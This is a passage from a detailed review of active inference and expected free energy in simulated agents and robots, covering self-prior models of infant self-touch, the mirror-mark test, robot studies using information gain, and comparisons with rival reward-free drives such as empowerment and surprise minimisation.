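In the second experiment, movement is continuous. The simulated body lies flat with its left arm fixed in place. The agent has three degrees of freedom, which are the right shoulder, the right elbow and the height of the right hand. The left forearm carries an array of 80 × 30 touch sensors. When the hand is no more than 10 mm above the forearm, it activates the sensors beneath it, and more strongly the lower it is. The hand has a radius of 6 mm, and the sticker is a disc with a radius of 4 mm. The sticker comes off if the centre of the hand stays within 10 mm of the sticker's centre for ten steps in a row.

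The agent can no longer count its observations, because it almost never has exactly the same one twice. One network compresses the touch array and another the joint readings, and the agent adds the two results to get a code of 64 numbers. The self-prior is a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between complicated data and a simple bell-shaped distribution. This mapping lets it compute the probability density of any observation. Familiarity therefore depends partly on the code, because spreading some sensations further apart than others lowers their density.

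The rest of the agent follows the design described earlier, with a recurrent state-space model and an actor and critic trained on 15-step imagined rollouts. Training lasted 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The agent moved at random in about half the episodes and followed its current policy in the others. Half the episodes also had a sticker at a random place on the arm.

After training, the agent moved its hand to a new sticker, kept it there and removed the sticker. Kim and colleagues tested eight trained agents in eight environments each, for 64 runs in total. On average, expected free energy fell when the hand reached the sticker and was lowest after the sticker had gone. Before that, the agent often felt two touches, one from the sticker and one from its own hand, which was even less familiar than the sticker alone. It went through this for a few steps because the more familiar sensations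 that followed outweighed it.

Kim and colleagues liken the self-prior to a body schema, a representation of the body's layout and posture that guides movement, usually without awareness. Their reason is that the agent reached for the sticker even when its hand was away from the arm, which an agent that recorded only touch would have had no reason to do. Such an agent would have felt a single touch on the arm thousands of times from its own hand, so the sticker would have seemed ordinary. The sticker is unusual only in combination with the hand's position. In the discrete example, an agent with a touch-only record would find the sticker as familiar with its hand at position 4 as with its hand on the sticker, and would find two touches at once very unfamiliar, so it would leave its hand where it was.

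The comparison between the self-prior and a body schema is fair but limited. The self-prior records which touches and postures go together, but a body schema also guides movement. In this agent, the world model does that by working out how to get from one posture to another. The agent also cannot move its left arm, so it could not bring the arm with the target towards the reaching hand, as infants often do.

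The continuous experiment is weaker evidence than the discrete one. Its score included information gain, its world model was still learning during training, and Kim and colleagues report no run without the information term or without the self-prior. They chose the seed for the trajectory they show because it showed the reach clearly. They do not say in how many of the 64 runs the sticker came off, or how often a randomly moving hand would remove it. The hand cannot go more than 15 mm from the forearm, and by a rough estimate it can remove the sticker from 5% of the area it can reach, so some accidental removals seem likely.

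The removal rule also makes the agent's aim hard to identify. Kim and colleagues reasonably take the continued contact as a sign of a persistent drive to reduce the mismatch. But an agent driven only to hide the sticker under its hand would also keep its hand there, and the sticker would still come off after ten steps. A rule that required the agent to pull the sticker away, and so to sense it exposed for a moment, would distinguish the two aims.

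### How far the goal is the agent's own

Neither experiment gave the agent a target posture, a reward or a fixed preference. In that sense the goal came from the agent's record of its sensations, although the experimenters decided what went into that record.

The continuous agent had a sticker in half its training episodes, but Kim and colleagues trained the self-prior on data selected so that only about 5% of episodes had one, because infants rarely have stickers on them. They kept this share fixed because the model did not use the order of its stored data, which made gradual changes hard to study.

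The discrete example gives an idea of how much this choice matters. Suppose the agent spends 10,000 steps moving at random, and for some share of them a sticker is on the arm, equally often at each of the three positions. A new sticker then appears at position 1 with the hand at position 4:

| Share of steps with a sticker | Gain from touching it, per step | Probability of going straight to it and staying |
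|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 nats | 99.7% |
| 5% | 4.0 nats | 89% |
| 50% | 1.4 nats | 14% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.2% |

These figures are illustrative, and the continuous agent would have its own. They suggest that if the agent had learned from an unedited record of its training, it might have reached for the sticker much less reliably. The self-prior in the continuous experiment therefore reflects what the experimenters thought an infant would typically experience, rather than what the agent actually experienced. In the discrete experiment, the agent learned from everything it felt, but the experimenters decided when the sticker appeared and how long it stayed.

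The designers also set the learning rate and chose the rule that familiar sensations are good. With the opposite rule, the same record of sensations could lead the agent to collect stickers. So the agent sets its own criterion only in the sense that it learns what is normal, while its preference for the normal comes from the designers. The same limit applies to information gain, because designers also choose to make the agent seek it.

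Fixed preferences, if added, would trade off against familiarity nat for nat. With the earlier preference for blood at 37 °C, a body temperature of 35 °C carries a penalty of 8 nats. In the discrete example, the penalty for leaving a new sticker untouched is 7.6 nats per step higher than for touching it. An agent with both preferences would treat a sticker as almost as urgent as being two degrees too cold. A designer would probably want to weight the terms, and the weights would have to come from outside the agent. Kim and colleagues leave the balance between motives to future experiments.

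### Finding a mark in a mirror

In 2026, Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi extended the idea to the mirror-mark test in *Active Inference with a Self-Prior in the Mirror-Mark Task*. Gordon Gallup devised this test for chimpanzees in 1970. The experimenter puts a coloured spot on the animal's forehead and watches whether it reaches for the spot on its own body when placed in front of a mirror. The simulated agent had vision and proprioception, the sense of where its limbs are, but no touch. It removed the mark in about 70% of cases.

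This task is harder than the one with the forearm because the agent sees the mark in the mirror but must reach for it on its own body. *Robot in the mirror* (2020), which presents an earlier model of the test for robots, describes two ways to do this. A subject can convert the mark's position in the mirror into a position relative to its own body, or it can locate the mark by landmarks such as the nose and mouth. The paper suggests that the second is more likely.

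An agent can pass the mark test without recognising itself. A self-prior over images and postures makes a marked face improbable because the agent has usually seen an unmarked one, and the agent can respond to this improbability without representing the face as its own. The test has the same weakness with infants. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) reports that infants who had passed the test became less inclined to touch their mark when people around them had marks too, and concludes that touching the mark may be neither necessary nor sufficient for self-recognition.

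The self-prior could explain this social effect if seeing marks on other faces makes a mark on one's own face more familiar. But the self-prior would have to change within minutes and carry over from other people's faces to one's own. Kim and colleagues (2025) expect large generative models to generalise in such ways but have not shown this.

Infants usually begin to touch the mark between 18 and 24 months, according to *Just Before I Recognize Myself*. Touch seems to help them learn to do this. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes a study by Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and others in which researchers put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of children aged about 14 months. The children reached for the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one. They went on to recognise themselves about two months earlier than children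 typically do. They were also ahead of two control groups without this experience, according to an abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*. *Robot in the mirror* cites similar work in which macaques did better at the mirror test after learning to connect a spot in the mirror with a sensation on the skin.

The 2026 simulation shows that a simulated agent can remove a mark without a sense of touch, and the infant study shows that experience of touch speeds up self-recognition. These findings are compatible, and an experiment could connect them by giving the same agent touch and testing whether it passes after fewer episodes. If touch made no difference, the model would be missing something that matters to infants.

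Culture may matter too. Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested children in Vanuatu and found that the proportion who passed kept rising after 24 months and levelled off by 36. Under the self-prior, a child who has rarely seen its own face has no familiar image for a mark to disturb, so it should pass later. A study that recorded how often each child had looked in a mirror could test this.

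### What infants could confirm or refute

The self-prior is broadly consistent with infant behaviour, since infants reach for things on their skin without being rewarded. This is weak evidence for the model, because explanations based on reflex, curiosity or reward also predict it. Stronger evidence would come from tests where the self-prior predicts something the other explanations don't.

The strongest existing support comes from another sense, hearing. CNRS Biologie's *Les nourrissons reconnaissent le son de leur propre voix*, a research notice from November 2026, describes a study in which infants heard their own voices raised or lowered in pitch. From about four months, they adjusted their vocalisations to compensate for the shift. To do this, they must have had some standard for how their voices should sound, presumably learned by hearing themselves. This is close to what the self-prior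 predicts, although a simple vocal feedback mechanism could produce the same correction without any general preference for familiar sensations.

The model's least obvious prediction about touch is that infants should reach earliest for the places they touch most often. An agent gains from covering a sticker with its hand only if it has often felt its hand on that spot. If it has never touched the place, the sensation there is unfamiliar with or without the hand, so it gains nothing by covering the sticker. Infants do reach for the mouth and chin long before the elbow, but the elbow is also harder to reach.

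Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring self-touch directly. *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self* mentions observations of infants a few weeks old who touched about twenty areas of their bodies with each hand. In *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026), researchers copied the recorded movements of real infants onto simulated bodies, one of which has 13,833 touch sensors. When they counted only contacts between body parts, some sensors responded and many never did. Training a self-prior on such recordings would replace random movement with the touches that infants produce. Researchers could compare its predictions with the ages at which infants reach each place on the body.

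A stricter test would vary who does the touching. For several weeks, a parent could guide an infant's own hand to one spot on its arm and stroke the matching spot on the other arm. In the model, guided self-touch should strengthen later reaching by making "touch under my hand" more familiar, while the parent's stroking should weaken it by making "touch without my hand" more familiar. If infants simply learn to locate touches, both kinds of practice should help. UT Austin's *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance* reports that simple practice with gentle touches at known places speeds up infants' reaching. If adults supplied those touches, the result is some evidence against the model, but not decisive, because brief practice might improve an infant's skill without changing what it prefers.

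The model also does not explain how that skill develops. According to *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, three-month-olds respond to a buzzer on a hand or foot by moving the whole body, and at five to six months infants move mainly the limb with the buzzer. Kim and colleagues gave the discrete agent a perfect model of its movements and tested the continuous one only after training, so neither experiment shows such stages. Testing the continuous agent every hundred episodes would show whether its early responses are equally diffuse.

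Another test would use an object that infants cannot remove. If they reach out of curiosity, their interest should fade once touching the object has become predictable. If they reach because the sensation is unfamiliar, they should keep trying until they get used to it, which could take much longer. The vibrating discs in the 2019 study by Chinn and colleagues don't answer this question, because the researchers coded how infants first made contact with each disc, not how long they kept trying. The model would also predict that infants settle for covering a still sticker but keep working at a vibrating disc, because a hand resting on the sticker feels much like a hand resting on skin, while a hand on the disc doesn't.

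*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) compares another agent without external reward more closely with infants. It simulates infants with one limb tied to a mobile above the crib. The agent becomes more interested in a movement when it wrongly predicts the mobile's response, and less interested when it predicts correctly. Like infants of five to six months, it moved the connected limb more than the others. It did not do so when the mobile moved just as often but independently of the limb, which matches the control groups in infant studies. Removing parts of the model one at a time showed that most of them were necessary. Kim and colleagues make only one such comparison, between the agent before and after it acquires a self-prior, and they do not compare it with infant data.

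Without independent measurements, the self-prior can explain too much. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might account for toddlers who open a cupboard door for an adult with full hands, because the toddlers have usually seen adults open the door and put things inside. But people can find a familiar pattern behind almost any action afterward. The explanation is testable only if researchers first record what a child has sensed and then predict what it will do. To test the sticker case, they could attach a soft patch to one place on an infant's arm for several days, then test that place and a new one. If the infant reached equally often for both, that would count against the model, provided its hands had been away from the patch for enough of that time.

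## Information seeking and preferences in robots

Unlike the agents that reached for a sticker, most robots have a task, which a person has to specify through a reward, a picture of the finished task or a demonstration. Robots that use expected free energy therefore usually combine information gain with a goal from outside. Judging expected free energy as a drive without external reward requires knowing whether each robot used information gain, an outside goal or both.

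### Learning to follow commands

For *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani simulated a robot that resembles a truck crane. It has two wheels, an arm with two joints, a 16 × 16 pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. In each episode the robot shared an arena with two coloured objects and received a command such as "push left blue dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands. The researchers trained ten robots, each with its own random seed, on 60 of these commands and tested them on the other 120.

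The robot earned a reward when it carried out the command. A tutor's voice also named any possible goal the robot achieved. If the robot was told to push the dumbbell but drove up to a green pole instead, it would hear "be near green pole".

The score for each step was

G = −η × (information gain) − reward − α × (entropy of the robot's actions),

with weights η and α. The reward stands where the preference term would normally be, and the entropy bonus encourages varied movement. The information gain is the divergence between the robot's belief about the hidden state after an observation and its world model's prediction just before.

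The world model learns to minimize this divergence because it is the complexity term in variational free energy, while the actor, the network that chooses movements, learns to maximize it. These objectives are compatible because the actor chooses a movement before the observation arrives, when a large expected divergence means there is something to find out, whereas the world model learns after the observation is fixed, when a large divergence means the model predicted badly.

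Suppose, with invented numbers, that one variable in the hidden state tracks contact with objects. The first time the robot pushes a dumbbell, the model predicts a value of 0 and the observation moves the belief to 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is 2² / 2 = 2 nats, which the actor receives as credit for the push. Training then shifts the model's prediction for that push to 1.5. The next push, which again moves the belief to 2, yields only 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 nats, so the actor can gain more by trying something else. The world model can't shrink the divergence by disregarding the robot's observations, because that would lower its accuracy.

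Tinker and colleagues calculate information gain from observations the robot has already received, whereas the usual formula averages over predicted observations. Their robot relies on an actor and critic trained on past episodes instead of scoring plans before acting.

After 60,000 episodes, robots with information gain for all their senses, including the tutor's voice, carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands. Robots without information gain carried out 41%, and reached 80.8% after another 60,000 episodes. Information gain therefore roughly halved the training time. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but is not strictly necessary for it.

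Both groups received a reward for reaching the commanded goal, so the comparison measures what information gain adds to a reward, not what it would achieve alone. Without the reward, a robot might have learned how objects move and even what the tutor's words refer to, but it would have had no reason to carry out the commands.

The tutor's voice may also account for part of the advantage. The tutor spoke only when the robot achieved something the researchers had defined as a goal, so a robot that sought information from the voice was also seeking out goals. Robots performed better with information gain for vision, touch and arm position than with none, and better still with information gain for every sense.

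Vocabulary size mattered at least as much as curiosity. When the robots trained on a third of only 48 possible commands, success on untrained commands fell to 29%. Each verb appeared in about four training commands, compared with ten in the full set, so the robots had less chance to separate the verb from the objects.

Information gain made a larger difference when the goal was hard to find. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested an agent on four simulated control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright and driving a car out of a valley. The agent learned its world model from scratch but received its reward function as a preferred prior. In its tenth episode it kept the pendulum upright for 75% of the steps, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods they tried. Without information gain, the agent failed to reach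 the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although random movement reached it. Until an agent has found the goal once, it predicts the same reward for every plan.

Schneider (2021), in *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, had already found this pattern in simulated object-handling tasks. The agents treated reward as an observation, and those that sought information solved tasks with rare rewards, while agents without directed exploration failed.

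### Goal images and demonstrations on physical robots

Physical robots are rarer in this literature. *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* (Murata, 2026) describes table-based active inference as limited to toy problems such as the T-shaped maze. Most experiments with neural networks also remain in simulation, according to *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025).

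Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, used a physical arm with six degrees of freedom, including the gripper. The arm faced a dish, a pot with a lid, a pan and one or two coloured balls. It received no reward. Its goal was a camera image of the finished arrangement, and its preferred prior was a Gaussian centred on that image. The rest of its expected free energy was information gain about the hidden state.

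A person taught the robot by steering it through eight kinds of movement, such as taking a ball from the dish to the pan, and recorded every workable pair of movements five times. One network compressed each 50-step stretch of movement, about ten seconds long, into one of 64 codes. Another predicted the state of the scene at the end of each stretch without predicting the steps in between. The robot scored all 64 codes and carried out the movement whose code had the lowest expected free energy.

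The robot succeeded in 116 of 164 trials, or 70.7%. A diffusion policy, a network that imitates the demonstrated movements directly, succeeded in 24.4% with the same goal images. The robot's success rate fell to 51.2% when Fujii and Murata removed the slowly changing part of the world model, and to 37.2% when it had to simulate every step of each candidate movement. None of these comparisons removed the information gain, so they support planning towards a goal image but provide little evidence about exploration.

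A separate test did concern exploration. The blue ball lay in the pan and the pot was closed, so the robot couldn't tell whether the red ball was inside. Fujii and Murata compared two actions, moving the blue ball towards its goal and lifting the lid, under two settings of the preference precision, which controls how narrow the bell curve is:

| Preference precision | G for moving the ball | G for lifting the lid | Robot's choice |
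|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Moves the ball |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Lifts the lid |

The two parts can be estimated separately from these scores, because the preference cost is proportional to the precision and the information gain doesn't depend on it. Moving the ball yields about 4.7 nats of information and lifting the lid about 6.3. At a precision of 100, the preference term favours the ball by about 100,000 nats, so the lid's 1.5-nat lead in information can't affect the choice. By this estimate, the robot would lift the lid only at a precision below about 0.0015, where its preference for the goal is very weak.

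The test confirms that the informative action has a higher information gain. But a person changed the precision to make the robot take that action, and Fujii and Murata did not test whether exploring helped the robot finish a task. Murata also presents a mobile robot that drives towards a place shown in a goal image. One network proposes candidate movements, and the world model scores each by information gain and closeness to the goal.

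Demonstrations can supply the preferences as well as the world model. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave each agent five demonstrations. A network learned to predict the states that a successful attempt passes through, using both the demonstrations and the agent's own successes. These predicted states are the agent's preferences. The score to maximise at each step is

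R = r − (r* − r) + 0.0003 × H.

Here r is the reward the model predicts for the agent's own path, r* is the reward it predicts for the preferred path, and H is the entropy of the predicted next state. The agent's score falls when r is lower than r*.

Preferences affect this score only through the reward they are likely to bring, so the method depends on an external reward. The score also has no information gain term. The entropy H measures how uncertain the agent is about the next state, whether or not any observation could resolve that uncertainty.

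Nguyen and colleagues trained two physical arms for 125 episodes each. The agent succeeded in 34% of the final attempts at a reaching task, compared with 29% for the best competing agent, and in 89% of those at picking up a block, compared with 81%. The five-point lead in reaching is small, since the results are averaged over four trials with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In simulation, the agent had a clearer lead on many of the 32 tasks.

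### Touch as a reason to explore

A robot has to act on an object to feel it, so touch suits an information-seeking agent. But according to *Tactile Robotics* (2025), robots have so far used active touch only for perceptual tasks, such as recognising textures and shapes, and mostly with simple taps, presses and slides.

In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) had a simulated gripper explore without any task reward. The gripper sought out movements whose results several networks predicted differently. Iten and colleagues calculated this disagreement separately for touch, vision and the robot's other internal variables, and gave each its own weight.

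Grippers that sought uncertainty in touch learned to approach an object, grasp it and lift it. Grippers that ignored touch rarely engaged with the object, because moving erratically through empty space gave them plenty of uncertainty. When four objects were present, a gripper driven by touch alone concentrated on about one of them, while one driven by touch and vision spread its grasps over about two.

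The researchers then labelled the recorded movements with a reward for picking up an object and placing it at a target, and trained a new controller on the recordings alone. The robot therefore discovered how to grasp without reward, which was used only later to teach it the pick-and-place task. The gripper had no preferred prior, so this is evidence for the information-seeking part of expected free energy. However, the designers steered its curiosity by giving touch more weight than the other senses.

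*Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated infant a manually designed drive for self-touch. The infant has 17,175 touch sensors, grouped into 68 regions. It earns 5 points the first time it ever touches a part of its body, 1 point for the first touch in an episode and up to half a point for each repeat. The points for repeats shrink to zero by the tenth touch and then become a penalty. The infant also earns points when either hand reaches a new part, when the number of parts touched passes totals such as 5 or 10, and when both hands have covered about the same number.

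After 8 million steps, the agent touched 32 of 34 body parts when training episodes began in a fixed pose for the first half of training and in random poses for the second. It touched only 26 when every episode began in the same pose, and 24 when every episode began in a random one.

Zarifis and colleagues describe this as learning from curiosity without external supervision. The agent calculates its reward from its own sensors, and the reward for new touches depends on its own history. But the designers decided that touching the body is good and that both hands should do equal work, and they chose which body parts count. The self-prior agent, by contrast, received no reward for touch.

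A second task exposed a weakness of the hand-written rewards. At every step, the agent earned points for having one hand in view and four times as many for having both. It learned to hold its left hand in front of its eyes about 99% of the time and almost never looked at its right. The points didn't decrease as a hand became familiar, so the agent could keep earning them from the hand it had found first. Parameter information gain would have fallen as the agent learned what its left hand looked like, which might have led it to look for the right one.

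### How much of the evidence is free of reward

| Study | Body | Information gain | Preferences | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker and colleagues | Simulated wheeled robot with an arm | Yes, about states | None apart from the reward | Yes, for the commanded goal |
| Nuijten and de Vries | Four simple simulated machines | Yes, about the model's parameters | The reward function in another form | Yes |
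| Schneider | Simulated object-handling robot | Yes, about the model's parameters | High reward | Yes, as an observation |
| Fujii and Murata | Physical arm | Yes, about states | A goal image | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Physical arms | No, only an entropy bonus | Learned from successful attempts | Yes |
| Iten and colleagues | Simulated gripper | Yes, as disagreement weighted by sense | None | None while exploring |
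| Zarifis and colleagues | Simulated infant | No | None | Yes, hand-written and internal |

Only two of these robots acted without any reward signal. Fujii and Murata's robot used both parts of expected free energy, but people supplied its goals and demonstrated its movements. Iten and colleagues' gripper taught itself, but in simulation and with only one of the two parts. None of the robots in the table learned its preferences from its own sensations alone, as the self-prior agent does. The strongest evidence for information gain comes from studies that added it to a reward and then removed it.

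### What limits larger bodies

The number of possible policies grows quickly with the size of the body. An arm with six joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 729 possible actions at every step and about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences of ten steps. Every way of avoiding a search through them all has a drawback. Fujii and Murata's 64 codes let the robot score all its options in 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when it simulated each step. But the robot can only choose among movements like those people showed it, and it commits to 50 steps at a time.

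An actor responds immediately, but Tinker and colleagues needed 60,000 episodes to train theirs, far more than the 125 that Nguyen and colleagues allowed for their physical arms. Nuijten and de Vries start with a plan and improve it by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the actions to lower the score. This method handles continuous movement without a list of options, but they have tried it only on machines with one or two moving parts.

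Larger bodies also need better world models. A robot that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick plans that its model is wrong about. Fujii and Murata's model once predicted two red balls in a scene that contained a single blue one, after a movement that nobody had demonstrated in that situation. Most of the robot's failures had a similar cause, and in some it went to put down a ball it had never picked up. Its information gain concerned only the hidden state, so it had no drive to test doubtful parts of the model itself.

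Murata reports that a model trained to reconstruct whole images has trouble with small objects because it concentrates on large structures such as the background. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to match each hidden state with the right image from a set, captures small objects better. In two simulated tasks, agents did best with a mixture of both methods.

The two parts of the score also become harder to balance as the amount of sensory data grows. Fujii and Murata's small colour images each contain 15,360 numbers. If a model sums the errors over all of them, a higher-resolution camera strengthens the preference even though the robot's goal is unchanged.

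The strength of the preferences also sets how much the agent explores, but the results of Nuijten and de Vries suggest that a designer need not choose it very precisely. The same strength worked on all four problems, and on the three where they varied it, the agent also succeeded with preferences ten times weaker. By contrast, the best weight for a competing method's exploration bonus changed from problem to problem. A robot with many senses may still need a separate weight for each, as the gripper did.

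A physical robot also has to decide in time. De Vries notes that a self-driving car may have only tens of milliseconds to predict an oncoming car's path, and that a drone has less computing power for each target as it follows more of them and its battery runs down. De Vries proposes dividing the agent's model into many small units that pass messages to one another, so that the agent can stop computing at any moment and act on its current beliefs. De Vries reports no benchmark comparisons for this proposal, and Nuijten and de Vries replaced the message passing with gradient descent when they turned to learned models.

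## How it differs from other reward-free drives

Expected free energy is one of several drives that an agent can compute without external reward. Iten and colleagues' gripper learned to grasp using information gain alone, and the simulated infant with 17,175 touch sensors used no part of expected free energy. Most of the other drives come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have the agent calculate its own reward from its observations.

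### Four rival drives

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for observations that its model failed to predict:

r = −ln p(o′ | s, a).

Here o′ is the observation that follows action a in state s, so the reward is the surprise. Many programs use the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations, which ranks observations the same way if the model assumes a bell curve of fixed width.

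Surprise minimisation reverses the sign:

r = ln p(o′).

The distribution p now comes from the agent's own past sensations. SMIRL, for example, fits p to what the agent has experienced since the start of the current episode. The self-prior is similar, because its preference term is also an expected log probability under a record of past sensations. But that record covers a much longer period, so a new sticker is still improbable under it.

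Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will sense. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions, A, can carry about a later observation, O:

empowerment = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. The first entropy is high if the agent can bring about many different observations, and the second is low if each action has a predictable result. A robot in a doorway that can reach any of four known rooms has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If its wheels slipped so badly that it ended up in a random room whichever one it chose, its empowerment would be zero. An empowerment-driven agent moves to positions from which it can reach many outcomes.

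The fourth drive, occupancy maximisation, favours variety itself. Moreno-Bote is among the researchers who proposed it. The agent maximises

Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ),

averaged over its possible futures. The first entropy measures how varied its actions are and the second how unpredictable the next state is. The designer sets the weights α and β, and γ is the usual discount factor.

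### The dark room

Suppose a robot is in a dark, silent room and can stay or leave. Its sensations in the room never change, so they soon stop being surprising. A robot that only minimises surprise should therefore stay for as long as it can. Animals and people do not behave like this, and critics of Friston's theory have used the example against it for years.

The standard reply comes from Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a paper in the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of the sensations from their average surprise under the agent's model. For example, suppose a robot's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 equally among four sights in a playroom, which are equally common there:

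| | Dark room | Playroom |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sensations | 0 | 1.39 |
| Average surprise under the robot's model | 3.00 | 1.44 |

The dark room has less variety but is more surprising to this robot, so the robot should leave. In expected free energy, the preferred prior serves as the model that determines what is surprising. By the same reasoning, some creatures can stay in the dark, and Friston and colleagues point out that animals adapted to caves do.

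Thornton objects to this reply in the same paper, because almost any behaviour counts as minimising surprise if the choice of model is free. He imagines camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears on camera, one robot does nothing, because it judges images only by their statistics and blobs are common. Another infers that there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that the choice isn't free, because evolution or a designer selects the model that does best in a given environment.

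*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) compares Friston's reply to an argument by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains behaviour and that people who talk to themselves when alone are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that self-reinforcement could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the same of self-prediction, since a theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still. They also cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so accurate prediction doesn't give anyone a reason to go and eat.

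In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that agents hold optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and act to make them true. They argue that the theory is testable because, once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

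In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply to Van de Cruys and colleagues by imagining a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need. They argue that few people would stay even then. Van de Cruys and colleagues could add predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the person wants, so the theory would still rely on the desires it was supposed to replace.

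This criticism is most serious for attempts to explain all human behaviour by one principle. Researchers can check an animal's preferred temperature without relying on its behaviour, but they have no obvious way to do so for a person's wish to dance. The criticism matters less for robots, because an engineer who writes a robot's preferred prior doesn't claim to derive it. But the robot then leaves the dark room only because of the prior the engineer chose.

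Sun and Firestone raise a further problem that expected free energy handles better. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene. If predictions caused the actions that fulfil them, this person's prediction would lead to more drinking. Expected free energy separates the forecast, q(o | π), from the preferred prior, p̃(o), so an agent can forecast a bad evening and still score it badly. Klein's hungry agent can likewise forecast its hunger and prefer to be fed. The drawback is that beliefs and desires are separate again, as Sun and Firestone think they should be.

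### Leaving the room to learn

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why agents avoid barren places from the question of why they explore new ones. Preferences explain the avoidance. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues use expected free energy to explain the exploration. An agent that minimises it over a long period has a reason to leave a dark room, even if leaving brings more surprise at first, because the information it gains outside reduces its later uncertainty.

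This reply works even if the robot doesn't dislike darkness, but only while there is something left to learn. Once the robot has explored the house, the information gain is zero everywhere and the dark room is as good as any other. Learned preferences can also outweigh curiosity, as they did when Pepper agents settled beside grey walls. Sun and Firestone add that people replay familiar songs, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip, although neither is likely to improve later predictions. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say whether the relevant period is a day or a lifetime. In a simulation, the designer must set this period as the number of steps in a policy, but for people it remains an open question.

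Empowerment gets the robot out of the dark room without a preferred prior or anything to learn. If nothing the robot does in the room changes what it senses, its empowerment there is zero, while at the doorway it is 1.39 nats. Running out of power would also reduce its empowerment to zero, so an empowerment-driven robot has a reason to recharge without being given a preference for a full battery. According to Biehl and colleagues, other researchers have used empowerment to keep a simulated two-legged body balanced without external reward. An upright body can presumably reach more positions than a fallen one.

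### The noisy television

Now put a television in the room that shows one of 16 patterns at random, a new one at every step. Beside it is an untested button, which either always lights a lamp or never does. The robot thinks the two equally likely, and it knows that the patterns are random. The drives score its next step as follows, in nats:

| Drive | Sit in the dark | Watch the television | Press the button |
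|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error curiosity | 0 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| Surprise minimisation | 0 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Parameter information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The robot driven by prediction-error curiosity never stops watching the television, because each new pattern is as hard to predict as the last. The robot that minimises surprise stays in the dark. The robot that seeks information gain about parameters presses the button and learns all it can from one press.

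The robot is immune to the television from the start only if it already knows that the patterns are random. Suppose instead that it begins by considering every set of probabilities for the 16 patterns equally plausible, and learns them by counting. The first pattern then brings 0.39 nats of parameter information. After 160 patterns, ten of each, another one brings 0.04, and after 1,600 it brings 0.005. The television therefore distracts this robot only for a while, although the prediction error stays near 2.77 nats throughout. Disagreement between networks, which many robots use in place of information gain, should fade in a similar way. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains that networks trained on the same noise come to make the same average prediction, even though all of them keep being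 wrong.

State information gain also depends on how the robot's model represents the television. If the model treats each of the 16 patterns as a separate hidden state, the robot learns which state the television is in whenever it looks at the screen. It gains 2.77 nats each time, so the full score with flat preferences would keep it watching as firmly as prediction-error curiosity does. If the model instead has a single state for "television on", which produces all 16 patterns at random, the entropy of the predicted observations and the ambiguity are both 2.77 nats. The information gain is the difference between them, which is zero.

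The television gives an empowerment-driven robot nothing, because the robot's actions don't affect the patterns. An occupancy maximiser with a positive β earns 2.77β nats per step from the television. With β at zero, it earns nothing from the noise and is rewarded only for the variety of its own actions.

### PRIME: learn first, then avoid noise

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar published PRIME, an agent with flat preferences that they tested against several of these rivals. They wanted a single drive that works both in unpredictable worlds, where surprise minimisation does well, and in predictable ones, where curiosity does. PRIME maximises

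U = parameter information gain − λ × (expected entropy of the next state).

The penalty applies to changes in the world that the agent could not predict even if it knew exactly how the world works. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe it as their own addition to expected free energy. The standard formula instead penalises ambiguity, which is zero when the agent sees the state directly. The two also leave out state information gain, which would then equal the entropy of the next state and reward the agent for noise.

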